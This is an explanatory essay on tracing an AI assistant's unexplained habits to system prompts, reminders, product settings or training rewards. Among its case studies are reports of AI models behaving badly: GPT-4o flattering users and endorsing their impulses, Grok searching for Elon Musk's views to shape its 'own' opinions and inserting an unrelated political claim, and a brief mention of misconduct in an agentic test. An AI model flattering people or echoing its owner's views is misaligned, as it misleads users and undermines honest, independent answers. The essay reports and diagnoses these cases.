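# Tracing an AI assistant's unexplained behaviour to its source, and the limits of public documents

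## What a deployed assistant consists of, and what it means to explain its behaviour

An AI assistant such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok is a product built around a language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The developer adds written instructions, settings, and software that carries messages to and from the model. Developers publish some information about their assistants. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, posts part of Claude's instructions online. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described how it trains its models, and it reports its safety tests for big launches in documents called system cards. A user can often work out from this material why an assistant behaves as it does, but sometimes the documents seem to contain no explanation.

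In the spring of 2026, for example, many users of Claude complained on Reddit that it kept advising them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, quotes one who often got this advice "at like 8:30 in the morning". A user looking for a rule behind it could check Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that carries the English instructions for the newest public Claude model of that spring. Its long passage on wellbeing covers self-harm, disordered eating and signs of psychosis, but doesn't mention sleep or bedtime. The advice might come from a rule that Anthropic has not published, a habit the model picked up in training, or a fault in the app. To tell these apart, one needs to know what happens between the user's message and the reply.

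### One message, from the screen to the model and back

When a user sends the message "Can you tighten this paragraph?", software called the harness builds a much longer input around it before the model receives it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex sends OpenAI's server a set of instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and a list of messages. Each message has a role that determines how much weight its content should have. The "system" role ranks highest, followed by "developer", "user" and "assistant".

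Before the user's message, Codex inserts a message about file permissions, any extra instructions from the user's configuration files, and a note on the current folder and command shell. That note has the "user" role, although the user didn't write it. The server then puts everything in order and supplies the content of the system message, so Codex's open source code doesn't show the whole input.

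Next, software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or parts of words. The model computes new tokens from these, and the software turns them back into text. This text may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on the user's machine. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and queries the model again. Bolin notes that this can happen hundreds of times before the user gets a final message.

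When the user writes again, Codex sends the model the whole conversation with the new message at the end. The model's weights do not change between messages, so it can use earlier messages only if they are in the input. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items once it passes a set threshold. This step is called compaction. From then on, the model works from the shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

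A chat app will differ from a coding tool in the details. But the instructions Anthropic publishes for its chat apps refer to tools, reminders and slots for data, so the same kind of assembly must happen there.

### The layers that can shape a reply

The lowest layer of a deployed assistant is the model weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to a given input. They are the same for everyone who uses that model.

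The next layer is the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation to instruct the model. Its general part is called the core system prompt. Claude's covers tone, formatting, refusals, political questions and much else. It can change while the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic lists versions for Claude Opus 4.7 dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November 2026. A new habit that a user notices in November may therefore come from a change in the instructions rather than in the model.

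The developer adds further blocks for particular tools and features, and these are easy to miss. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the assistant about the tool, it still gave detailed rules for using it and said they came from a block outside the published core. The published text also omits the tool descriptions, as Willison found with Opus 4.7.

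Other material differs from user to user or arrives mid-conversation. Memory consists of notes drawn from earlier chats, and users can set preferences for tone and style. The product also injects text, which means it adds instructions or data to the model's input during a conversation, usually without showing the user. Anthropic names six reminders and warnings of this kind. One, for long conversations, goes at the end of the user's own message; others follow when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags something. The core prompt includes the reminders' names but not their wording. It also has a slot for the current date and time, but the page shows only the empty slot. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model received the time of day, or whether that time was correct for the user's time zone. This matters when trying to explain why an assistant suggested going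 to bed in the morning.

Some layers of an assistant contain no text. The reasoning effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic lowered the default in its coding tool Claude Code from "high" to "medium" on 4 March 2026 to cut waiting times, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Routing sends a request to one of several models or servers, sometimes without the user's choice, so two people who picked the same name from a menu may get replies from different models or servers. An output filter checks the model's text and can block or replace it, so the model may not have written a refusal that the user sees.

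The harness is the software that joins these parts, and like any software it can have bugs. If it drops half of the history, the assistant will seem forgetful even though the weights and instructions haven't changed.

The same model is usually part of several such stacks. The web app, the mobile app, the coding tool and the API (which lets programmers send text to a model directly) are product variants, each with its own instructions and settings. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the published Claude prompts, states that updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. A programmer can therefore use the model without the app's instructions, and comparing its behaviour there with its behaviour in the app is one of the few experiments an outsider can run.

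### Post-training: examples and rewards

Pretraining first shapes the weights by training the model to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such lists are common online. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer usually starts by collecting good replies and adjusting the weights to make similar replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The model picks up whatever the examples have in common, including things nobody meant to teach. If older models wrote the examples,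 the new model can also pick up their quirks.

Reinforcement learning follows imitation. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's system scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. These scores are called reward signals. Developers normally use several, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. No one had written an instruction to flatter. The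 effect of a reward signal is stored as numbers in the model's weights, so an outsider cannot find it by reading the model's instructions.

### What counts as unexplained

A behaviour is *unexplained from public documentation* if no document the developer has published states its cause or contains an instruction to produce it. This is judged for one product variant, with one model, on one date, and only documents that apply to that variant and model and were published by that date count.

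A prompt should count as "asking for" a behaviour only if it calls for that behaviour specifically. The published Claude prompt tells the model to care about people's wellbeing, which might lead it to advise users to sleep. But the same instruction could just as easily lead to reminders to drink water or call a friend, so it doesn't explain why users get advice about sleep in particular. The instruction is a possible cause, but to establish more than that, someone would have to remove it and see whether the advice stops.

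The definition also does not specify what the developer knows. OpenAI noticed in November 2025 that its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and published its explanation on 29 April 2026 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Until then, if an answer about databases mentioned a goblin, the behaviour was *undocumented* because no public text gave its cause.

Users also say "nothing explains this" in other situations, which call for different next steps. Sometimes the behaviour is documented, but the user has not found the document. For example, a parent who asks Claude Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog may get a skateboarding axolotl instead. The published prompt forbids drawing known characters and illustrates the rule with this same request and the same axolotl. Willison tried the request and got nearly the same reply. In a case like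 this, the user can find the explanation by searching the prompt's text.

The behaviour may instead be *documented for another product variant*. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 banned talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant. This is good evidence about Codex, but at most a lead for someone using ChatGPT, because the two products may not share a prompt. The same caution applies to documents about training. Anthropic says that its constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, covers only its "mainline, general-access" models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

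Finally, the behaviour can be *contradicted by the documents*. The flattery of April 2025 is the clear example, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Such a contradiction makes a deliberate rule less likely and a side effect of training or a fault more likely, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Trigger, origin and remedy

"Why does it do that?" can mean what sets the behaviour off now (the *trigger*) or why the system has the tendency at all (the *origin*). Both differ from the *remedy*, the change a developer makes to stop the behaviour.

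The origin, trigger and remedy of a behaviour can lie in different parts of a deployed assistant. Suppose an assistant sometimes ends its replies with "Safe travels!", even after a question about tax returns. The origin is a tendency in the weights, left by post-training with a reward signal based on human ratings. The raters liked warm farewells, and many of the conversations they rated happened to be about trips. The tendency rarely shows until the app starts adding a note to the model's input whenever a user's phone is far from home, which makes the note the trigger. When users complain, the developer does not want to retrain the model for such a small problem, so the remedy is a line in the core system prompt that forbids travel wishes unless the user mentions a journey.

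An outsider who tests through the API, where there is no location note, sees no farewells and may wrongly conclude that the app contains a rule to wish people safe travels. If she reads the prompt after the fix, she finds the ban, which is evidence that the behaviour existed and that the developer minded it, but little evidence of where it came from. If the developer had deleted the note instead, the farewells would have stopped even though the tendency remained in the weights and could reappear when a user mentioned an airport.

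OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. They appeared most strongly when that personality was selected, and when they turned up in Codex with GPT-5.5, the company added a line to the prompt. In response to the flattery of 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Prompt edits are quick, so developers often put the remedy in the prompt, whatever caused the behaviour. Training on one kind of task can also affect behaviour in a rather different one. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats about ethical dilemmas eliminated misconduct in a test where the model acts on its own with tools.

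Any puzzling behaviour therefore raises three questions. Was the model *told* to do it, by the core prompt, a feature block, memory or injected text? Was it *trained* to do it, by examples or rewards? Or did the *product around it change*, in its settings, routing, filters or harness?

An assistant's behaviour can have more than one cause. In early 2026 users of Claude Code complained of a general drop in quality, and Anthropic eventually found three separate causes: lower reasoning effort, a caching fault and a new instruction to be less wordy. Each affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, and the combined effect, as Anthropic put it, "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". The users were right that their results had got worse, but the causes lay outside the model, which Anthropic had not swapped for a weaker one.

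## Published system prompts, and the instructions they leave out

Written instructions are easier to check than any other possible source of a strange behaviour, because they are in plain language and a reader can search them in a minute for an instruction to behave that way. But this only works if the developer has published the instructions that applied to the chat in question, and most developers publish none for their chat apps.

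### What each developer publishes

Anthropic announced on 26 August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts of its Claude apps, which ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* calls a rare move for the industry. The archive now has a page for each model, some with several dated entries, and goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024, according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. It covers the website and the desktop and mobile apps, but not Claude Code or Claude Cowork, a desktop app for office work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made this cut for its Fable 5 models. A user who found that Claude Code behaved differently afterwards could not have compared the old and new prompts on Anthropic's pages.

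Even for the chat apps, the published pages are incomplete. Between 27 October and 29 November 2026, Anthropic added a statement to the index page that, for current models, the pages give one version of the core system prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish. Before this statement, outsiders knew that the tool instructions were missing, but they had little reason to doubt that the core was the same in every chat. If a chat had web search on, the published prompt may therefore include lines that the model did not receive in that chat and omit others that it did.

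xAI, the company behind Grok, has published prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub since May 2025. GitHub records each change with its date, so a reader can see when a line came or went. OpenAI publishes the instructions of its coding tool Codex as part of the tool's open source code (the line against goblins is among them), although its server still supplies the system message. There is no equivalent for ChatGPT. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chat systems, which puts Google's Gemini in the same position as ChatGPT. His description also passes over xAI. Perhaps he doesn't count it as a major lab, or perhaps he no longer regards its repository as a good guide to the live product. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that the GitHub files match what Grok receives today.

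Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) gathered 1,309 system prompts in July 2025 for *Who Controls the Conversation?* Only 13 were prompts that companies had officially released for their own chat assistants, nine from Anthropic and four from xAI. Another 17 were Microsoft templates for developers, and two came from code used at the US Veterans Administration. The rest came from public collections on GitHub, including prompts that users had leaked.

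Developers who keep their prompts private can cite security, since an attacker who knows the instructions may bypass them more easily. Security researchers who spoke to ITPro thought this risk was small, because many attacks work without knowledge of the prompt. One academic added that people should not overestimate the system prompt's importance, and the cases below partly support his view.

### Finding a line, dating it and comparing versions

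A system prompt instruction best explains a behaviour when it applies to the same product and model and the behaviour was absent before the instruction was added. For example, Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, but in the app it can tell users that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page with English instructions, contains these dates. The passage, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". A programmer who asks the same model through the API, without this prompt or web search, should therefore not get this answer.

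Usually the reader has to do more work, such as comparing two versions of the prompt. Suppose a parent asked Opus 5 in September how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a toddler, and Claude gave a number. In November the parent repeats the question, and Claude asks for the child's age and weight, then refers the parent to the label or a pharmacist. The model's name has not changed, but the prompt of 30 October has a passage on children's medicines that the prompt of 24 July lacks. It forbids Claude to give a dose from memory if it cannot find the product's label. The passage is a very good candidate for the cause because it calls for this behaviour and appeared between the two conversations, though the parent would still have to check that web search was off both times.

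Behaviour is harder to trace to the prompt when comparing different models, because the weights change too, but the comparison can still show which lines are new. The table compares three published prompts from 2026. Two are from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the Russian and German editions of pages in English. The third is the October prompt for Opus 5.

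| Line in the published prompt | Fable 5, 9 June | Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| No song lyrics, poems or passages from books | no | yes | no |
| No "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward" | no | yes | yes (since 24 July) |
| Claude may end an abusive chat after one warning | yes | no | no |
| No thanking people merely for reaching out | yes | no | no |
| No dose of a child's medicine without the product's label | no | no | yes |
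| No asides between dashes, no "not X, but Y" | no | no | yes |
| Six reminders named, without their wording | yes | yes | yes |

Willison has automated this kind of comparison. His software copies each prompt from Anthropic's site and stores the versions in order with their original dates, so standard programming tools can mark every added or deleted word. A second program has an OpenAI model summarise the changes, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions when they might affect its opinions.

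The most striking addition Willison found in Fable 5.1 was the rule on lyrics. It also covers poems and prose, in whole or in part, and extends to a chorus, the last lines of a song, or a melody written out note by note. Once Claude has refused a request, it must keep refusing narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Works first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and ignore what the user says about it. Willison connects the rule with a lawsuit over lyrics that two music publishers had filed days earlier. The connection is plausible, but it is a guess about Anthropic's motives, and the rule can explain a refusal whether or not the guess is right.

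The rule is useful as evidence because it is detailed. General caution about copyright could have many causes. But if Fable 5.1 recites a Keats ode, refuses the last line of a recent song, and refuses again when the user asks for only half of that line, its behaviour matches the published rule so closely that the rule is very likely the cause. Willison's birthday banner test is even stronger evidence of this type, because Claude offered the same skateboarding axolotl as the example in the prompt.

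The same rule explains much less about Opus 5's behaviour, because none of the three entries for its published prompt bans lyrics. The model name in the menu also doesn't always show which published prompt to check. According to the Opus 5 prompt, the app may redirect questions from people who chose Fable to another model, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Deleted instructions are harder to interpret than added ones. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, looked at two instructions that Anthropic had dropped after Claude 3.7. One was to count letters step by step, and the other was to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, to catch any alterations. Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", both in the app and through the API, and got the right answer each time. He then tried an old riddle about a surgeon and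 a boy, altered to state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. Claude answered, again in both places, that the boy must have two fathers, and restoring the old instruction did not fix this without further prodding. The counting instruction seems to have become unnecessary, but the puzzle instruction was removed while the fault it addressed was still there. These were informal trials with a handful of questions, but they are enough to show that the removal of an instruction is poor evidence that the problem it addressed has been fixed.

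Deleting an instruction can also release a tendency that the instruction had held back. A paragraph in the Fable 5 prompt instructed Claude never to ask people to keep talking and never to thank them merely for getting in touch. Fable 5.1's prompt omits that paragraph. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) wonders whether it had led to abrupt endings or to people using Claude less, but he has no data for either idea. If Fable 5.1 is clingier than its predecessor, no instruction in the new prompt explains it, so the tendency must have another source. The new prompt still includes a related rule elsewhere, that Claude should not try to make users stay when they are ready to stop, so anyone who looks only at the deleted paragraph will overestimate the change.

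### Rules that apply but are not on the page

A reader comparing the published prompts could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had removed Claude's tool for ending conversations. The Fable 5 prompt said Claude could use the tool if a user was abusive, after a single warning. Willison found that the Fable 5.1 prompt replaced this with a passage on self-respect, which says that Claude need not apologise to a user who is unnecessarily rude and should not become increasingly submissive. But the rules that Fable 5.1 gave Willison still covered two uses of the tool. A user can ask Claude to end the chat, in which case Claude first confirms that they know this is permanent. Claude can also end the chat as a last resort against persistent abuse, after trying several times to redirect the conversation and then giving a clear warning.

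These rules differ from the old published ones and are more detailed. Claude said they came from an unpublished block, one of several for features such as memory and web search. That statement alone is weak evidence, since a model can be wrong about its own prompt. But it fits with Anthropic's later admission that it uses prompt versions it doesn't publish, and with a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt from 2025, in which instructions for tools follow the published text. An outsider who saw Fable 5.1 end a chat and checked only the official page might have attributed this to training, when the cause was probably an instruction.

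The missing blocks can be long. Willison counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions alone in that leaked copy. Those instructions strictly banned song lyrics in any form, more than a year before a similar rule appeared in the published prompt for Fable 5.1. So a refusal to quote lyrics in 2025 may well have come from a written rule, even though the official page didn't include one.

Breunig, who works partly from an unofficial copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, gives two more examples. The older search instructions called for one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer ones call only for as many as a good answer needs. Another block lists the financial details that count as sensitive, including salary, savings and debts, but allows Claude to store a user's monthly rent or the name of their bank. A user who wondered why Claude remembers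 their rent but not their salary would find nothing about it on Anthropic's page.

Breunig's unofficial copy has the same rules on bullet points, word for word, as the official page, so at least that part is accurate. The parts that Anthropic doesn't publish can't be checked this way, and errors or inventions there would be hard to spot, so unofficial copies are best treated as a source of hypotheses.

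### Reminders that arrive during a conversation

Some instructions are added only after a chat has begun. Anthropic's published prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 name the same six reminders without giving their wording. The names suggest subjects such as images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property. The prompts describe only the long-conversation reminder, which is there to help Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations".

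Suppose a user has been discussing a theory with Claude for two hours and sends another message about it. The app adds the reminder below the user's text and sends both to the model, but the user sees only what they typed. Claude's reply is then cooler than the last one, and the user cannot tell why.

In 2025 some users saw the text because the app showed it in the display of Claude's thinking. Fitzgerald quotes several sentences from it in *The Long Conversation Problem*, including instructions to skip flattery and never open a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating, to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing, and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Together, these would be enough to turn an enthusiastic partner into a sceptical one. Fitzgerald says this happened, and he quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up being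 about the reminders.

His article is a polemic, and its claims about psychological harm rest on anecdotes. The wording he reports is more credible, because the sentence about flattery also appeared in the published prompt for Claude 4, and the sentence about mania and psychosis is almost identical to one in the published prompt for Fable 5. The same instruction can evidently appear at the start of a chat in one version of the product and in the middle of a chat in another. This matters for tracing because an instruction in the system prompt should affect the first reply, while a reminder produces a change partway through. A user who suspects a reminder can ask Claude the same question in a new chat. If the old tone returns, something about the long conversation caused the change, but it could have been the conversation's content or a shortened history rather than a reminder.

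Fitzgerald's remedy is to move such instructions out of sight altogether. The survey by Neumann and colleagues suggests that most users want the opposite. They first sorted their 1,309 prompts into seven topics, such as the assistant's role, its communication style and safety, partly by hand and partly with software. They then showed real examples to survey participants and asked about benefits, risks, transparency and control. Of the 109 people whose answers they analysed, 43.1% said they had known that system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and 11.9% had been unaware.

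About 89% of respondents wanted at least some transparency. They disagreed about the form, with 27% favouring full prompts and 23% preferring summaries. Asked when they wanted this information, 60% chose the first use of a product and 55% chose system updates. Information at updates would help most with a sudden change in behaviour. Many respondents wanted transparency despite its risks, since 73% accepted that publishing prompts raises valid security concerns. Although 79% wanted some control over the instructions, only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

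The sample is small and consists mostly of regular users, with 44% using AI at least daily. The participants had also just read an explanation of system prompts, which may have made them keener to see more and may have led some to believe they had suspected all along that such prompts existed. The share of the general public that has never heard of system prompts is probably well above 12%. The paper also notes that people who cannot see a prompt may attribute its effects to the model itself.

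### What a ban reveals

Many lines in a system prompt forbid something. Willison compares them to warning signs, which make readers suspect that someone once did what the sign forbids. On this reading, a prompt is partly a list of things the model used to do before its developer prohibited them.

The published prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include the line 'Claude avoids saying "genuinely", "honestly", or "straightforward"'. The stated reason is that Claude is honest by default and such words come off as disingenuous. This line cannot have caused Claude's habit of using these words, since it is an instruction to avoid them. Willison says users had been complaining about the style. Breunig calls the line a "hot fix" and suggests that either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or someone reported it too late in development. In either case, the habit is in the model's weights and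 the prompt suppresses it.

*Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks Boost Safety and Tool Use*, a machine-written summary of Willison's April comparison, states that the line was in the prompt for Opus 4.6 and that Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7 because the model no longer needed it. The summary may have got details wrong. If it is right, the line had returned by July for another model, as one would expect if each round of training leaves the habit stronger or weaker.

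An instruction against a behaviour doesn't prove that the model had the habit. A company may ban something as a precaution, and the rule on lyrics could owe more to legal concerns than to anything Fable did. Developers also copy text from one prompt to another. The Opus 5 prompt had the line on "genuinely" in July, more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 came out with the same wording, so the line may not be a response to anything Fable 5.1 did. Mentioning something in a prompt may also make the model think of it more often. Willison wonders, not entirely seriously, whether Fable 5.1 now thinks about axolotls slightly more than it otherwise would. A plain text search can also mislead, because the Fable 5.1 prompt uses "genuinely" a second time, in a passage that asks Claude to acknowledge people's bad experiences with crisis services.

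Developers sometimes confirm that a system prompt compensates for a weakness in the model. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this and with some child-safety issues. Because the fix is in the app's prompt, a programmer who uses the model through the API would not get it unless they wrote similar instructions.

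Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 write dense paragraphs that read like bullet points without the bullets, and he partly blames a system prompt that discouraged lists. This is a reasonable explanation for Fable 5, whose prompt told Claude to avoid bullets in reports and explanations. A model that still tends towards short separate points might well run them together in a paragraph. But the published prompt for Opus 5 has never had this rule, and from July onwards it allowed lists wherever they help with clarity. If Opus 5 writes in the same way, either the unpublished versions of its prompt contain the old rule or the style comes mostly from training. Nobody seems to have tested which, though developers can check by removing a line from the prompt and measuring the difference, as Anthropic eventually did with a word limit in Claude Code.

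### Two Grok cases

In May 2025 Grok started to bring up claims about violence against white people in South Africa when users of the social network X had asked about something else. xAI explained that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political subject. The symptoms fit this. A single topic that suddenly appears in replies to unrelated questions looks much more like a new instruction than like a gradual product of training. Outsiders could not have confirmed it at the time, however, because xAI began to publish Grok's prompts only after the incident. (Neumann and colleagues place the "unauthorized changes" in July 2025 and connect them with Grok's hate speech that month, which seems to run two separate episodes together.)

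By the second case, in July, outsiders could read the prompt, but it didn't contain the explanation. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, subscribed and asked: "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's stance, then searching his posts on X, before it answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches, but not everyone did. In one reported run, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

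Willison found no mention of Musk in the prompt or the search tool's instructions, although an instruction to consult him was the obvious explanation. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources that represent all sides, and it allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. At another user's suggestion, he then changed "who do you" in the question to "who should one". This time Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on each side, despite the request for one word.

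The prompt, model and tools were the same for both questions and only the wording differed, which suggests that Grok searched for Musk's views because it was asked for *its own*. Willison inferred that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and that it used Musk's opinions as a clue to its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. His test is elegant, but the evidence is limited because he ran the second question only once and Grok doesn't always respond in the same way. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions about abortion and US immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. Apparently, Grok searched for Musk's views only when a question was contentious and also asked for its own view.

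xAI's own account came within days and agrees closely with Willison's. On 13 July the company added a comment to the prompt which stated that this was not the policy it wanted, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI explained that the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but that it knows it is Grok 4 by xAI, and so it looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company. The same post described a related fault. Asked for its surname, Grok searched the web because it had none, and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

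The prompt may have contributed to the behaviour. Its first line identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and a later line mentioned searching when a controversial question requires it. Both details appear in the reasoning that xAI describes. Neither line asks for Musk's opinion, and only a test with the lines removed could show how much they affected the model's behaviour.

xAI put the remedy in the prompt as well, adding a line that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For the surname problem, it added a separate instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Readers can follow such edits almost day by day in the public record of changes. Neumann and colleagues show that on 9 July xAI removed a permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for the "Ask Grok" function on X, and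 that it added a similar one on 12 July. On 11 July, Willison still found the older permission in the prompt of Grok 4, a different product variant.

The dated record shows that Grok was searching for Musk's views before the line naming him was added to its prompt. Someone who first opened the prompt on 16 July might have mistaken that line for the cause of the searches. xAI promised to fix the model, so even the company that wrote the prompt did not think the prompt caused the behaviour.

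## Training as the source: habits that no instruction contains

xAI located the origin of Grok's searches in the model rather than the prompt, which means in weights that no outsider can read. The easiest way to see a habit of this kind is to use a model with no system prompt at all. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API. They asked "Is 5+8=13?" and got the answer "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

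Nobody at Anthropic can have wanted that answer, and the model evidently had the right sum. The error depended on the wording. Asked each question 20 times, Haiku wrongly answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5 equal 7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues think the model learned in training to contradict people, and that questions of a certain form now trigger this habit. They can't check, because Anthropic has not published Haiku's training data.

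### How a habit gets into the weights

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. If most coding questions happen to use formal English, the model may learn to answer formal English with code. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky" post-training, after the chunks of data.

Rewards also create habits by accident. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question about tax software, and the two that joke about a "paperwork gremlin" score slightly higher because the scoring system rewards playful writing. The score applies to the whole reply, so training makes everything in those two replies a little more likely, including the word "gremlin". Most such accidents cancel out over thousands of tasks, but if a word keeps turning up in highly scored replies, the model uses it more and more.

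A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a trained habit can appear under any prompt, though its strength will vary. When Murray and colleagues repeated their search for odd behaviour with Anthropic's published prompts in place, the failure rates fell a great deal, but not to zero. The prompts may have worked partly by telling the model how to behave and partly just by being long. In a test on an open model, almost any text placed before the question weakened a learned habit. Even examples of the bad behaviour made it less common than it was with no added text. The researchers guess that this happened because the training examples had no text before them, so a longer input resembles them less.

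This complicates the comparison between an app and the API. A habit that is obvious through the API may be faint in the app even if the app's prompt has no rule against it.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are the best-documented trained habit in a commercial assistant, because OpenAI examined scores and data that outsiders never see. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

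The count showed that the rise was more than a few people remembering funny replies, and that it began when a new model launched. It did not show whether the model was responsible. People might have been asking about goblins more often, or the model might have picked up internet slang. Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) mentions that "goblin mode" was Oxford's word of the year for 2022. OpenAI has not published the starting rate. If 4 replies in 100,000 mentioned goblins before the launch, 11 did afterwards, and hardly any user would have noticed. OpenAI did not find the figures alarming at the time.

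The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed it too. This time OpenAI looked at which personality setting people had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

As OpenAI points out, a general internet trend would have spread the goblin mentions more evenly. But the Nerdy prompt might have caused them without any special training. It called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language, although the parts OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. People who pick a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

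OpenAI then used Codex to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared how each reward signal had scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it had scored replies without them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' taste for fantasy games cannot explain the difference, because both groups of replies answered the same task.

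The figure gives the share of datasets in which replies mentioning creatures had an advantage, but not the size of that advantage. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, they had none. The figure also does not show whether the word itself raised the scores, since replies with goblins may have scored well because they were more playful overall. Training makes the model more likely to use the word in either case.

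The reward explained why Nerdy replies mentioned goblins so often, but OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and a third of the goblin mentions were in other replies. OpenAI therefore measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins at successive points in training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 2 to 6 per 100 replies, mentions without it might have tripled from 2 to 6 per 10,000, an increase that few users without the prompt would see.

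Training rewarded a style in one situation and the model adopted it in others, which is called transfer. The result counts against the idea that the model had learned to mention goblins only when asked to be nerdy. It doesn't quite prove that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions elsewhere, because some other part of training could have raised both rates. Retraining the model without that reward and counting the mentions would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such test. The company says the evidence "suggests" transfer, which seems right.

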